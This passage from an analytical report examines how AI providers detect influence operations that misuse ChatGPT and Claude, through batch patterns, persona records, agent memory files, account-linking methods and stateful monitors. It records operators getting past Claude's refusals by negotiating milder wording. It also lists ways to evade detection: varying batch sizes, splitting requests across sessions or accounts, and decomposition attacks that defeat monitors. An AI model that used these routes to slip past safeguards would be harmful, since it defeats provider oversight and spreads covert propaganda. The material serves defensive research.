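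Many of these requests could also come from an honest marketing department. Social media managers report on their reach, test topics and formats, and use the word "persona" for an imagined typical customer. Requests that mention backup accounts or hidden coordination are harder to explain innocently, although a researcher who studies fake accounts might also mention them.

In Dark Clark, the Russian operation in Latin America, the operators mainly used ChatGPT to write reports to an unknown superior. According to Bot Mutiny, in most cases OpenAI did not see them making campaign content with its models. But Antoniuk reports that they did have ChatGPT forge documents meant to look leaked and write scripts for audio recordings. Some of this material appeared online, and a few of the false claims became prominent enough that fact-checkers examined them and officials denied them.

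A search for propaganda alone would have missed most of this operation. The Social Research Center, the research platform the operators apparently controlled, published on the Indian diaspora in Latin America and the region's relations with India. Lautman (2026), in *OpenAI Disrupts Another Russian Influence Operation With Possible Links to Prigozhin's Network*, counts more than 60 articles, many of them original research. A provider would see nothing suspicious in such an article. The reports connected the center with the forged emails to schools in Lima and with efforts to damage Ukraine's reputation and influence politics in Argentina and Bolivia.

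The reports were less useful for working out who employed the operators. In them, the operators claimed credit for a made-up story about Argentina's president, Javier Milei, buying Cartier collars for his dogs, and for anti-Milei graffiti in Buenos Aires. Others had already linked both to Politology, a Russian network that grew out of the organisation of Yevgeny Prigozhin, the late founder of Wagner. The operators also repeatedly asked ChatGPT about Politology and Wagner. They may have worked for Politology, but they were known to take credit for other people's work, and anyone curious about Russian influence might ask the same questions. OpenAI did not attribute the operation to Politology.

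Darren Linvill, who studies influence operations at Clemson University, told Huo that the operators were using AI as a shortcut, as many other people do, but "in this case it helped get them caught". Operators could avoid being caught this way by writing their own reports, as their predecessors did.

The Iranian operation that OpenAI named "Bogus Bylines" also drafted internal reports in ChatGPT. Most of its work looked more innocent: the operators polished long articles in English and wrote pitches to editors. A freelance journalist in Tehran might do the same, but would pitch under one name, while the operators used seven. The earliest article OpenAI found appeared in July 2025 and the latest in October 2026, the month OpenAI announced the bans. Despite the internal reports, OpenAI could not identify the operators.

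### Hidden location, named employer

The Iranian propaganda workers whom Anthropic caught named their institutions, although they made an effort to hide their location. The case, which Anthropic labels GTG-34001, involved three accounts. Anthropic does not say whether the workers used the chat product or the API, but its references to conversations suggest chat.

The first user worked on material for the Islamic Culture and Communications Organization, part of Iran's culture ministry. Claude helped produce ministerial documents with official branding, including a nine-part plan for influence abroad and arrangements for the Supreme Leader's funeral. The user wrote that the role of cultural attachés was "not to be the narrator, but the director" of the stories they promoted.

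The second operation was a "cognitive warfare" command room in a seminary in Mashhad. Its leaders ran a content factory called Manjanegh, or "Catapult", where dozens of activists repackaged the security services' public reporting under personas with no visible link to those services. Paid campaigns then spread the material across more than 100 channels on Iranian platforms.

Anthropic linked the third account to a director-level official at the Bina Cultural Observatory, part of another state propaganda body. This user wrote messages in the voice of a spokesperson for the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps. During the 2026 war with the US and Israel, the operation also attributed false claims to Western research institutions such as RAND and Brookings.

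Civil servants use chatbots for plans and official documents, so naming a ministry is hardly suspicious alone. A scholar of Iranian propaganda might also paste in pages about "soft war", the term these operators used for their programme. And a user can lie about an employer, as a joke or to get someone else blamed. Anthropic therefore needed other evidence. It had the branding in document footers and public sources that confirmed the roles of the Mashhad leaders. For the Bina official, it also had account telemetry (technical records of how the account was used).

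The Iranian operators disclosed information partly because their tasks required it. For example, it is hard to get help with a ministry's plan for a state funeral without revealing that the ministry is planning one. Operators could replace names with placeholders and fill them in afterwards, though this would be much more of a nuisance for a whole office than for one document. Placeholders also would not hide every clue. All three operations drew on "Jihad al-Tabyin", a state doctrine that treats propaganda as a religious duty, and its language appeared throughout their sessions and planning documents.

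### VPNs, phone numbers and office hours

Using a VPN is weak evidence that someone is running an influence operation. The Chinese, Russian and Iranian operators in OpenAI's reports from June to October 2026 all used one, as did the Iranians whom Anthropic banned. But OpenAI does not allow access from China or Russia, so a student in Moscow who wants help with homework has to get around the same block. Within those countries, a VPN does almost nothing to distinguish operators from other users. Elsewhere, people use VPNs for privacy or because their employer requires it.

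Foreign phone numbers have the same problem, since ordinary Iranians who want to use Claude also need a way to register. People who move to another country also often keep their old number. Both clues can show that a user is evading a regional ban, which may be enough reason to close the account, but they don't show what the user is doing with it.

When a group of accounts is active mostly during the same office hours, it suggests that the operators are doing a job rather than pursuing a hobby. For example, one group of ChatGPT accounts drafted suspicious emails to American officials mostly during Chinese business hours. Timing doesn't identify the job and only roughly indicates its location, because Taiwan, Singapore and Western Australia share Beijing's time. An operator could blur the pattern by adding an evening shift, or remove it by having software send the requests at random times.

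These clues are also easy to count twice. Simplified Chinese prompts, a VPN and a working day that starts at 9 a.m. Beijing time all follow from living in China, so for a user who lives there, seeing all three is barely more suspicious than seeing one. A request to write as an American mother is stronger evidence, because living in China does not explain it.

Payment records can be better evidence because they may lead to a named person. Lautman reports that in July 2026 the research group INPACT/All Eyes on Wagner found invoices showing that Politology had paid for ChatGPT and Claude. The invoices were tied to a man who coordinated Politology's activities in the Central African Republic. The group did not establish whether those accounts were connected to Dark Clark. An invoice shows only that someone bought a subscription, as millions of people do, and an operator can pay with somebody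 else's card.

### How careless were they?

Most of these operators hid something about themselves, such as their location from the provider or their nationality from readers, and the Data Center Bandwagon team planned how to hide its coordination from Facebook. Yet they described their work to a chatbot, probably because they thought of it as a kind of word processor and forgot, or never considered, that the company behind it might read what they typed.

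Other operators' requests gave away less. The Burke Institute operators used ChatGPT mostly for isolated promotional posts, and OpenAI discovered the larger operation by tracing those posts to the website. The French agency behind the fake local newsrooms sent Claude standardised requests to write and rewrite articles. Anthropic saw signs of coordination when the agency's sites published almost identical articles within three minutes of each other. So providers can still catch such operators, but they have to rely more on public traces and patterns of use.

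The known cases don't show whether most operators are careless, because careful operators are the least likely to be discovered. But the cases do suggest that operators learn slowly. In February 2026, OpenAI publicly described how a user linked to Chinese law enforcement had exposed a campaign by having ChatGPT edit status reports. The Dark Clark operators were still using ChatGPT to report to their superior on emails they said they had sent in May. They may never have read OpenAI's report, or they may have decided that the convenience was worth the risk.

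Anthropic sees operators becoming more cautious and putting more effort into masking their connections and rotating accounts. Most of the precautions it lists hide who the operators are rather than what they are doing. But a manager could hide more of what they are doing with one instruction to keep plans and reports out of foreign chatbots. If operators had followed that instruction in Data Center Bandwagon, OpenAI would still have had Chinese prompts for comments by supposed Americans, and matching posts on X. In Dark Clark, it would have had only some forged documents, a few audio scripts and some questions about Wagner.

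## Which patterns of automated use reveal an operation?

Even an operator who never mentions a boss or a fake account has to request the text, and software that requests text in bulk tends to do it the same way every time. A provider can therefore study the requests' output format, batch size, timing, and instructions repeated word for word, as well as their topic. OpenAI says it looks at "patterns of threat actor behavior rather than isolated model interactions".

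The form of API requests is good evidence of whether software or a person wrote them, but much less useful for telling propaganda from marketing, because honest publishers automate their work for the same reasons propagandists do. A repeated instruction is usually strong evidence of an influence operation only when it contains something an honest business wouldn't need.

### Seventy newsrooms, one template

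LKM Company, the French advertising agency behind about 70 fake local news sites, seems to have told Claude little about its clients. Anthropic, which labels the case GTG-54002, pieced together how the network worked:

1. The agency registered the sites' domains from France within ten weeks in mid-2025 and ran them all on shared infrastructure.
2. It had Claude write new articles and rewrite real ones by legitimate journalists.
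3. Every prompt demanded the same things: an answer in JSON, text formatted in HTML, exact character limits, and three to four internal links per article.
4. The sites published the results under the names of reporters who did not exist.
5. Each site had a matching X account. More than 250 other fake X accounts, most of them created in June and July 2025, amplified the articles.

JSON is a data format that gives each item a label, such as "headline" or "body", so that a program can pick it out. HTML is the code that web pages are written in. Someone who just wants to read an article doesn't need either, but a publishing program needs them to put each piece of text in the right place on the page. A friendly opening remark from the model could break the program. Internal links lead to other pages of the same site. Anthropic thinks the agency designed the articles to raise the sites' search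 rankings.

A respectable online publisher might ask for all of this. Mass rewriting is common too. The Media Online (2026) reports that the French journalist Jean-Marc Manach had counted 1,000 AI-generated news sites by February 2025. More than 40 French media outlets took legal action against one site that plagiarised about 6,000 articles a day, a rate that would match LKM's 8,913 known articles in a day and a half. So LKM would not have stood out by its format or volume.

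Much of the evidence that the sites were deceptive came from outside Claude:

| Clue | Where it appeared | Ordinary counterpart |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed JSON, HTML, lengths and links | Requests to Claude | Any automated publisher |
| One story rewritten with opposite slants | Requests to Claude, then the websites | Exercises in spotting media bias |
| Politics added to a story that had none | Requests to Claude, then the websites | Opinion columns |
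| Shared hosting, domains registered in a burst | Websites | A newly launched chain of local papers |
| Reporters who do not exist | Websites | Pen names |
| Almost identical articles within three minutes | Websites | Papers that run the same agency story |
| Commenting accounts created in the same two months, many with AI-generated photos | X | Hardly any |

The infrastructure linked the public sites to the Claude account. The sites were all behind a single deployment, and Anthropic published the deployment's identifier so that other companies could look for it.

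None of this identified a client. Only 318 articles, less than 4% of the total, dealt with the Democratic Republic of Congo, though Anthropic describes a heavy focus on the country. The audience was a better clue to the client. In the first weeks, most of the fake personas following the network's X accounts had ties to Congo, and the Congolese news page was the most shared in the operation.

Anthropic probably didn't find the account through the template, either. It says it found the account through ongoing investigations into influence operations in the region. The articles published within three minutes of each other came out on 11 September 2025, and the ban followed in December at the earliest, judging by the period the report covers. Anthropic then built detections for the operation's behavioural signature, the combination of usage signals by which it could recognise the network if it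 returned, as it also did after the Kenyan, Bangladeshi and Emirati cases. The evidence that providers use these patterns to recognise known operations is therefore stronger than the evidence that they use them to discover new ones.

### The same story for opposite audiences

LKM's most revealing habit is rewriting one story in opposite political directions. Most publishing software that adapts an article changes its language, length or reading level but keeps its argument. A business that turns the same report into a left-wing story for one site and a right-wing story for another doesn't seem to care which version is accurate. The agency also moved stories to unrelated regions in other countries, without their original context.

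A user can have honest reasons to want both versions. A teacher might use them in a lesson on media bias, and a researcher might need thousands of such pairs to test whether a model leans left or right. But neither would publish them on sites falsely presented as independent newsrooms.

A provider has to compare requests to notice the contradiction. A simple text-matching program can find two requests that contain the same source article if the operator pasted it in unchanged. A person or another model then has to read the instructions and see that they call for opposite political slants. LKM made this easier by using one Claude account. If it had used separate accounts for the left-wing and right-wing sites, each account would have looked like an ordinary partisan publisher.

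Operations that promote only one position don't produce this signal. In Sponsored Discontent, the operators had ChatGPT translate publicly available Chinese articles into Spanish and expand them, and the results consistently criticised the United States. Such requests are very ordinary. OpenAI found a more useful pattern by comparing its records with Latin American news sites, which often published the articles on the day ChatGPT produced them. This timing connected the accounts to the articles but did not show that anything was covert, since a freelance translator's work might appear just as quickly.

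### Batches and clocks

The Kenyan operator asked for exactly 50 tweets at a time, and in several sessions had Claude add a button that copied the whole set. The program in Bangladesh requested 15 headlines, 3 full stories and 15 image prompts per run. Anthropic's totals for that operation are at least 1,500 headlines, 300 stories and 1,500 image prompts, and those minimums equal the output of exactly 100 runs.

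A constant batch size suggests a quota or a program, and a provider can easily search for it. But an online shop might also request product descriptions 50 at a time, and the Kenyan operator also used the same template for retail brands. An operator who knows about the signal can vary the batch size, for example by asking for 47 tweets and then 53.

The pattern of requests doesn't even distinguish one kind of misuse from another. In June 2025 OpenAI described people who used looping scripts to mass-produce résumés for fake job applicants, each with a consistent work history and references. A program that produces invented voters would send similar requests, repeating the same instructions with new names and biographies each time. To tell the two apart, the provider has to read the requests and work out what the biographies are for.

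Timing has the same weakness. An influence operation's script can send requests at three in the morning or exactly on the hour, but so can software that produces a daily weather bulletin. The accounts in "Peer Review", a Chinese surveillance operation rather than an influence operation, were active during Chinese business hours, and OpenAI judged the volume and variety of their requests to be consistent with manual prompting. It also thought that several people may have shared one account, which would obscure each person's pattern of use.

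A post can also appear long after the request that produced it. The Bangladeshi operator wrote a second script that scheduled YouTube videos about a month ahead. A provider that looked only for posts appearing just after its model wrote them would have missed these videos.

### A hundred personas and what they liked

The operations above mostly used the model to write. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering malicious uses of Claude* (2025) describes a commercial network that also used Claude to decide how its fake accounts should behave. The network ran more than 100 accounts on X and Facebook for clients in several countries. When a real user posted, Claude chose whether a given persona should like, share, comment on or ignore the post.

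The operator stored each persona as a structured JSON record and updated its attributes, past engagement and the themes it promoted, according to the full case study quoted in The Hacker News' *Claude AI Exploited to Operate 100+ Fake Political Personas* (2025). An account could therefore stay in character for months on both platforms without anyone having to remember what it had said. At least four campaigns used this system. One promoted the United Arab Emirates as a place to do business and criticised European regulation, while others concerned European energy security, Kenyan politicians and Albanian figures.

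Anthropic did not publish the prompts, but the system probably worked roughly as follows. A program collected a stranger's post and sent it to Claude with a persona's record. Claude decided how the persona should respond and, if it chose to comment, wrote the reply in the persona's voice and language. The program carried out the decision and added it to the record. Claude also wrote prompts for image generators and judged the pictures they produced.

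If the model's answer is just "like", the output contains no propaganda, and a monitor that reads only outputs would find nothing wrong. The comments were fairly innocuous too, promoting moderate political views. None went viral, although the accounts engaged with tens of thousands of real users. The useful evidence is in the inputs, which give a series of invented people political positions and strangers' posts to react to.

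Persona records are common in honest work. Anthropic's *Build customer personas* recommends that companies have Claude turn interviews and survey responses into profiles of typical customers. *Using AI for User Representation*, an analysis of 83 prompts that researchers had used to generate personas, found that more than half asked for structured output such as JSON, and about three quarters inserted data or variables into a template. A search for such templates would find a lot of market research.

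Using a model to run a company's marketing isn't unusual either. According to Anthropic's *ChatPlace gives solo creators an AI marketing team with Claude*, ChatPlace's software creates content and communicates with audiences "on autopilot" for 100,000 monthly users. Anthropic's *Advolve automates digital marketing with Claude* calls Claude the "central orchestrator" of an advertising platform. Anthropic also used "orchestrator" to describe Claude's role in the fake-account network. Unlike the fake accounts, ChatPlace's fitness trainers and beauty experts are real people promoting their own businesses, but a provider can't confirm that from the format of a request.

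The operator revealed more by instructing the accounts to respond with humour and sarcasm when other users accused them of being bots. A shop's chatbot might also make a joke, but the shop loses little if the chatbot admits that it is a bot.

Anthropic caught the network with a mix of methods. Classifiers sort individual requests or answers into categories such as harmful and harmless. Anthropic's analysis tool, Clio, groups similar conversations, and hierarchical summarisation condenses many exchanges into short summaries and then summarises those. Clio can also measure features such as the number of human messages in each conversation. This could help separate scripts from people, since a script that sends every job as a new request produces conversations with only one such message. Anthropic did not disclose which method flagged the network first, so the case is weak evidence for any one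 of them.

Outsiders couldn't try the detection because the 2025 report contained no exact prompts, as a security researcher complained in a blog post reproduced in AI Incident Database's *Why Prompts Are the New IOCs You Didn't See Coming!* (2025). (IOCs are indicators of compromise, the technical details that defenders share to help others find the same attacker.) The researcher guessed what the prompts looked like and wrote search rules for them in NOVA, an open-source tool that combines keyword matching, similarity of meaning and a language model's judgement. One guessed prompt was a question about whether "my bot account" should like a post, but the real program could work without the word "bot". A rule built on such guesses would catch careless operators and people testing the rule, but it might miss the network described in the report.

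### One doctrine file, hundreds of sessions

A language model doesn't normally remember earlier sessions, so an operator who wants consistent work has to supply the background each time. The easiest way is to keep it in a file that software adds to every session. In the case Anthropic labels GTG-84002, the operator did this with an AI persona called "Deadshot", which ran on Claude inside the operator's private platform. Hundreds of sessions included a master doctrine file that described the persona's mission as "a coordinated transatlantic and regional operation to dismantle the Muslim Brotherhood globally".

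Repeated text is common in legitimate use. A bank's chatbot begins every conversation with the same instructions, and a publisher sends its style guide with every article. But a repeated file saves an investigator work, because software can easily find near-identical text, and someone who has read the file once understands the setting of hundreds of sessions.

The doctrine file was especially useful here because the tasks seemed unrelated. The operator profiled 18 members of the European Parliament, which any lobbying firm might do. In other sessions, the operator produced human-rights reports, testimony for the United Nations, and dossiers on UN experts who had criticised the UAE's conduct in Sudan, and managed about 300 fake influencer accounts. The file described all of this work as part of one campaign and named senior UAE officials as the intended recipients.

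Even so, the mission statement didn't prove that the campaign was covert. Governments and think tanks openly oppose the Muslim Brotherhood, and some might use equally dramatic language in an internal document. The work itself contained better evidence of deception. The operator set up a front organisation that copied the identity of a real Swiss one. It was also paying for the influencer network, whose apparent independence was described in an internal report as its "greatest strategic asset".

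Operators could make such files less revealing by leaving out the purpose and the recipients and keeping only rules about tone, sources and subjects to avoid. The model would probably still write usable briefs, but it would have less guidance on unusual tasks. The people who write these instructions may also want to state the purpose so that colleagues can understand the files.

### Code for a thousand accounts

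The operators of GTG-84005, the Malaysian election platform, used Claude Code to build the software that managed their fake X accounts. Much of what they requested was code, so a provider looking for large batches of tweets could have missed them.

The code had to perform some tasks that revealed the operation. It "warmed up" each new account by making it behave like a real user for a while before it joined a campaign. It regularly renewed the accounts' cookies (small files that a website uses to recognise a browser) and IP addresses to make the accounts harder for X to detect. A setting determined how many artificial views each target should receive, such as the million requested for the prime minister's account.

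Most of the platform's features resemble tools with legitimate uses. Email marketers warm up new addresses so that spam filters won't block their messages. Companies that collect public web data constantly change IP addresses, and software testers simulate thousands of visitors. Political parties use census and electoral data to target voters, as this platform did in all 222 Malaysian constituencies. A setting for artificial views on a politician's account is much harder to explain. The operators presented the platform as a defence against disinformation, although they advertised it in their own documentation as a "military-grade" system for "political operations".

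When Claude refused requests, the operators negotiated milder wording and kept building towards the same capability. Milder wording might defeat a monitor that looks for suspicious words. It would help less against one that analyzes what the code does, because a program that gives fake accounts new IP addresses must contain code for doing so, whatever the operators call it. However, the operators could have requested each function in a separate session and assembled the platform themselves, so that no single session looked as suspicious.

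A provider also can't tell much about the size of an operation like this from the number of requests. Once the software works, it can like and share posts without calling a model. The platform did use AI to rewrite news several times over for its fake outlet, Malaysia Pulse, so one part of the operation resembled LKM's. But a provider would see the account-management work mainly while the operators were building or repairing the software. Anthropic says its internal detections found the Malaysian account, but doesn't say whether the code, the rewriting or the dossiers triggered them.

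### Agents with lasting memory

An agent is an AI model that works through a task in many steps, often using tools, without a person directing each one. Some agent platforms save notes in files and give them to the model in later sessions. According to Anthropic, influence operations increasingly keep their instructions in these memory files rather than in individual prompts.

The clearest example is GTG-84006, the Iranian opposition network that used Claude through a shared agent called "Viktor". Anthropic linked it to the People's Mojahedin Organization of Iran (MEK) and its political front. Each workspace on the platform had its own long-term memory, and over time the operators added lists of banned words, approved sources, rules for managing accounts and ways to avoid detection. One of them loaded the MEK's founding doctrine as "strategic base data" for others to reuse. The agent could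 then keep producing material without a person directing every session.

Automation removes some of the provider's clues and adds others. A person who types prompts all day reveals their working hours, makes odd requests and sometimes complains about their boss. An agent produces fewer of these clues, and its activity may continue overnight. But the operators have to write down rules that a human team might have agreed on in conversation, including rules for avoiding detection. The provider receives these rules whenever the platform sends them to the model.

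Most of these rules are harmless on their own. Newspapers keep lists of banned words and approved sources, and any company that lets an agent write in its name would do the same. Account rules are normal for an agency with many clients. Only the instructions for avoiding detection are clearly suspicious, and an analyst still needs to read them, because a company might tell its agent how to keep newsletters out of the spam folder.

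The material an agent is given to read can also reveal more than its prompts. To impersonate a real activist, the operators had the agent read about 8,400 of his Telegram posts and told it in Persian that it was now him. The network also analysed nearly 52,000 archived messages to build psychological profiles of dozens of people in Iran. A legitimate email assistant may also read its owner's old messages to copy their style, but it doesn't usually compile the arrest histories of the people it writes to, as this network did.

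An operation can send fewer prompts and still involve as many people. The network had a committee that approved material and a review process that ran from correctors to managers. *Agentic Influence Campaigns*, a digest of Anthropic's tests of its model Claude Mythos Preview, reports that the model needed substantial human direction for most steps and could not manage a network of personas effectively by itself. Later models may need less help. The version of Mythos Preview with full safety training refused both test scenarios from the start, so the results describe what a model could do if it did not refuse.

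A provider may also see only part of the memory, because the platform stores the files and may send the model only the passages relevant to a task. A request for an Instagram caption might then include the list of banned words but nothing about the MEK. The person asking for the caption might not know the plan either. Anthropic notes that, with a central setup, people producing content never need to coordinate with one another or know who else is involved.

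Reused instructions may become less distinctive if operators share them. One operator in Anthropic's report was building a course to teach the workflow to others. If students copy the teacher's files, the same banned words and evasion rules could appear in otherwise unrelated campaigns, and a provider that relied on the match would treat them as one operation.

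## How are separate accounts tied to one operation?

The operator in Bangladesh who generated fabricated news with "fake_news_3.py" rotated through 29 Claude accounts to get around usage limits and avoid detection. Anthropic, which labels the case GTG-54006, attributes all 29 to a single person in Gaibandha District but doesn't explain how it connected them. Providers tend to describe the evidence for a link in their threat reports but not how they found it. Social media researchers have a similar problem and publish their methods, so their work is the best available guide to account linking (showing that separate accounts belong to one operation).

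### Three or four runs each

The output Anthropic reported amounts to at least 100 runs of the script. Across 29 accounts, that averages 3.4 runs, or roughly 52 headlines and 10 stories, per account.

If the operator divided the work evenly, a provider that examined only accounts with more than ten such runs would have missed all 29 accounts. A limit of two runs would have flagged them all, along with every small publisher that briefly tried out the API.

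If the provider instead counts how often each instruction arrives across all accounts, the same activity appears as 100 nearly identical requests from 29 accounts, which is much harder to overlook. Anthropic doesn't say how evenly the operator used the accounts, so a limit on each account might have caught a few busy ones, but it would have missed the others.

Counting exact copies of an instruction is the simplest way to pool records across accounts, but it fails when the wording varies. Methods from social media research compare many features at once.

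### The standard method

Pacheco, Hui and colleagues (2020), in *Uncovering Coordinated Networks on Social Media*, start from the assumption that real users act more or less independently. If two accounts behave more alike than independent users would, someone may be coordinating them. Their method has eight steps, which reduce to roughly these:

1. Choose a kind of behaviour that independent users would rarely share, such as retweeting the same obscure posts.
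2. List which accounts did what and how often, and drop accounts with too little activity to judge.
3. Give rare features more weight than common ones.
4. Compute how similar each pair of accounts is.
5. Keep only the strongest links.
6. Extract the groups of accounts that those links connect, and read what they posted.

The usual weight for step 3 is the inverse document frequency:

weight = ln(N / n)

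A feature's weight is ln(N / n), where N is the number of accounts and n is the number that have the feature. Among a million accounts, a feature that 29 share has a weight of ln(1,000,000 / 29), or about 10.4. A feature that half share has a weight of ln 2, or about 0.7, and one that all share has a weight of 0.

Multiplying each account's count for a feature by the feature's weight gives a list of scores. For accounts A and B, with scores Aⱼ and Bⱼ on feature j, the cosine similarity is:

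similarity = Σ AⱼBⱼ / (√ΣAⱼ² × √ΣBⱼ²)

It is 1 if the two accounts have the same features in the same proportions and 0 if they have none in common.

In the invented example below, two accounts run the same propaganda script and a third belongs to an honest publisher. The last three columns give the number of requests with each feature.

| Feature | Accounts with it, out of a million | Weight | Account A | Account B | Publisher |
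|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The script's instruction | 29 | 10.4 | 4 | 3 | 0 |
| A request for JSON output | 500,000 | 0.7 | 10 | 2 | 10 |
| The publisher's style guide | 50 | 9.9 | 0 | 0 | 4 |

On the raw counts, account A is more similar to the publisher (0.86) than to account B (0.82), because A and the publisher both ask for JSON so often. With the weights applied, A and B score 0.99, while A and the publisher score 0.03. The cosine compares proportions rather than totals, so it hardly matters that B sent fewer requests than A. The method therefore suits operations that spread their work over many accounts.

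Pacheco and colleagues used these two formulas to study retweets about the White Helmets, the Syrian rescue group. They kept the strongest 0.5% of links and found one cluster of accounts that promoted the group's critics and another that promoted its supporters. They also applied a simpler similarity measure to images from the Hong Kong protests and found 315 accounts in three clusters, which also took opposing sides. The researchers say the method doesn't identify intent or authenticity, and they recommend that someone inspect each cluster by hand.

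Some later researchers have been much stricter about which links between accounts to keep. *Israel-Hamas War on X* (2026) compared accounts by their retweets, hashtags, URLs, wording and images, and kept only the strongest 0.001% of links. That left 542 of 49,333 accounts, in 11 groups, which the researchers then examined individually.

A percentage cut-off always keeps some pairs of accounts, however strict it is, so a researcher who applied it to a platform with no coordinated accounts would still get a list of the most similar pairs.

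### Similar by chance

A newer paper from some of the same researchers tries to fix this by asking how similar two accounts would be if nobody were coordinating them. Silva, Pote and colleagues (2026), in *A null model to detect coordinated online behavior*, simulate accounts that pick items at random, in proportion to how popular the items are, with as much activity as the real accounts have. They draw 100,000 random similarities for each combination of activity levels and calculate:

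p = (1 + k) / (1 + 100,000)

where k is the number of random similarities at least as high as the real one. A small p means that chance is a poor explanation. Their weight is also slightly different, ln(1 + N/n), which gives a feature that half the accounts share a weight of 1.1 instead of 0.7 but hardly changes the weight of rare ones.

Correcting for account activity can reverse a conclusion. In data on a Cuban influence operation, two pairs of accounts both had a hashtag similarity of about 0.74. The p-value was below 0.01 for the less active pair but above 0.9 for the busier one, meaning that most random pairs with that much activity would have been even more similar. The similarity typically expected by chance rose from about 0.2 for accounts with ten hashtag uses to more than 0.9 for accounts with 500. Similarly, two big API customers might look alike just because each sends many kinds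 of requests.

Silva and colleagues tested eight versions of the method on nine operations that a platform had already identified, mixed with ordinary accounts that posted about related topics. The best version had an average AUC of about 0.75, meaning it ranked a random operation account above a random ordinary one about three times in four, where random guessing would score 0.5. Results varied widely between operations. The method separated the accounts in a Venezuelan operation almost perfectly, but it scored 0.34 on one of the Iranian operations, so it usually ranked the ordinary accounts higher. An investigator who didn't already know which accounts belonged to an operation would have no easy way to tell whether the method was working.

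These methods also need a fair amount of data about each account. Silva and colleagues required at least ten relevant posts and ten different items, and in one Chinese operation only 124 of 699 accounts had enough. The Bangladeshi accounts, with three or four runs each, might have failed a similar test. Pacheco and colleagues avoided part of the problem by choosing features that are suspicious in themselves. For example, they linked any two accounts that posted the same sequence of at least five hashtags on the same day. A long, unusual instruction to a model could serve the same purpose, because a single match would be strong evidence of a link.

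### What a provider could compare

Providers don't publish their algorithms in their threat reports, so how they adapt these methods can only be inferred. A provider could compare the wording of instructions, uploaded files, payment cards, network addresses, devices and active hours instead of retweets and hashtags. The same weighting would apply. Among a million accounts, a payment card shared by two would weigh 13.1, while a VPN address shared by 5,000 would weigh 5.3.

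The provider could combine all this evidence or keep each kind separate. *Detecting Coordinated Activities Through Temporal, Multiplex, and Collaborative Analysis* (2025) describes both approaches in social media research. Combining the evidence makes groups easier to find with standard tools, but keeping it separate preserves the reason for each link. That reason matters because two accounts with the same payment card and unrelated requests may belong to spouses who share the card.

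Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) gives the clearest description of the evidence a provider uses in practice to link accounts, though it isn't about influence operations. Three Chinese AI labs used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect Claude's answers and train their own models on them. Anthropic says that it attributed these campaigns through correlated IP addresses, request metadata and signs of common infrastructure, and that in some cases other companies had seen the same actors. In DeepSeek's campaign, accounts with shared payment methods sent identical patterns of requests at coordinated times.

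Anthropic gives the example of a prompt that asks Claude to act as an expert data analyst. The prompt looks innocent on its own, but it became suspicious when hundreds of coordinated accounts sent variations of it tens of thousands of times, all seeking the same narrow ability.

Accounts can also be linked by how they react to an event. When Anthropic released a new model, one of the labs, MiniMax, redirected nearly half its traffic to the new model within 24 hours. In a later campaign, which Anthropic attributes to Alibaba, traffic quickly shifted to a second set of accounts after nearly 5,000 were banned. If the banned accounts' requests resume elsewhere almost at once, the two sets are probably connected. They could share an operator, or a reseller could have moved all its customers to new accounts.

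Accounts that use separate cards and addresses may still be linkable through the text of their prompts. In *Can Prompt Anonymity Protect Your Identity From LLM Providers?*, Pham, Sheils and colleagues (2026) tested how well a provider could recognise people from their prompts alone. They converted each conversation into an embedding, a list of numbers that places texts with similar meanings close together, and matched anonymous conversations to those of known users. When set to wrongly match no more than 10% of unknown users, the method correctly identified 50–75% of programmers from at least one conversation, but only about 10% of general chatbot users. The test on programmers had only around 30 people to recognise.

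Researchers tried to group anonymous conversations by author without knowing who wrote them. The groupings scored between 0.4 and 0.6, where 1 would be perfect and random guessing scored 0.1 to 0.3. Groupings this accurate would be useful for choosing which accounts to examine, but they would be far too unreliable for banning people.

Programmers may be easier to recognise because they keep returning to the same project. Influence teams also keep returning to the same project, so their accounts might look more like programmers' accounts than like those of people who ask miscellaneous questions. But matching accounts this way could also link two people who work on the same subject and have never met.

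Research on public accounts has had equally uneven results. *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs* (2026) used language models to match Hacker News accounts to LinkedIn profiles, and found 45.1% of the true matches at a setting where 99% of the proposed matches were right. At the same precision, it found only 2.8% of the true matches when linking Reddit users across different film forums.

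### Monitors with a memory

Most safety monitors judge one conversation at a time, so they can't detect that 29 accounts are asking for the same thing. A stateful monitor also keeps track of earlier requests, including those from other accounts. Brown, Bhargav and colleagues built one that works in real time, described in *Stateful Online Monitoring Catches Distributed Agent Attacks* (2026). It gives each new request a suspicion score and groups it with the most similar earlier requests. Usually the check ends there. If the request looks suspicious, or its group has accumulated several moderately suspicious requests from different sessions, a language model reviews the evidence together and decides whether to refuse the new request.

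The monitor was tested on simulated cyberattacks that split the work among several accounts and hid it among harmless conversations. A campaign counted as caught if the monitor refused any of its harmful requests.

| Harmless conversations per attack conversation | Monitor | Campaigns caught | Harmless conversations refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | With memory | 81.1–87.2% | 2.35–3.09% |
| 10 | Without memory | 75.0% | 2.72% |
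| 100 | With memory | 65.8% | 1.47% |
| 100 | Without memory | 55% | 1.47% |

At a more aggressive setting, with 100 harmless conversations for each attack conversation, the monitor with memory caught 85% of campaigns and refused 4.3% of harmless conversations. The ordinary monitor had to refuse about 9% of them to catch as many campaigns. Memory added almost no delay for about 99% of requests.

The improvement is modest, and Brown and colleagues found that it shrinks as harmless traffic grows. Influence operations are presumably much rarer than one conversation in a hundred at a big provider, so these figures may be too optimistic. Memory also caused errors. In an early version, ambiguous requests stayed in memory too long and made later, harmless ones look more suspicious.

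*TwinGate* (Sun, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a detector that uses no account data. It reads a stream of anonymous requests and looks for pieces of the same harmful goal. The paper also introduces a dataset of 3.62 million requests. On goals that were not in its training data, the detector caught more than 76% with a false positive rate below 0.2%. One part of the detector learns to group requests that serve the same goal even if their wording has little in common. Alone, it might also group requests from innocent people who ask about related topics, so a second part checks for ordinary similarity of meaning to prevent false alarms.

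Neither detector was built to find propaganda. The attackers in these tests divided a forbidden task into different pieces, each of which looked harmless. Influence operators more often have every account do the same job, which should make their requests easier to group. But the grouped requests may still not look harmful. Fifty tweets that praise an energy minister are legal and ordinary, and a model given all fifty together may have no basis for flagging them without evidence that they will be posted under fifty false names.

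Sun, Zhao and colleagues (2026) proved in *Decomposition Attacks Across Unlinkable Identities* that request records alone can't establish whether separate accounts serve one actor, however good the detector. A provider therefore needs reliable identity checks or some other outside evidence.

### One playbook, no shared infrastructure

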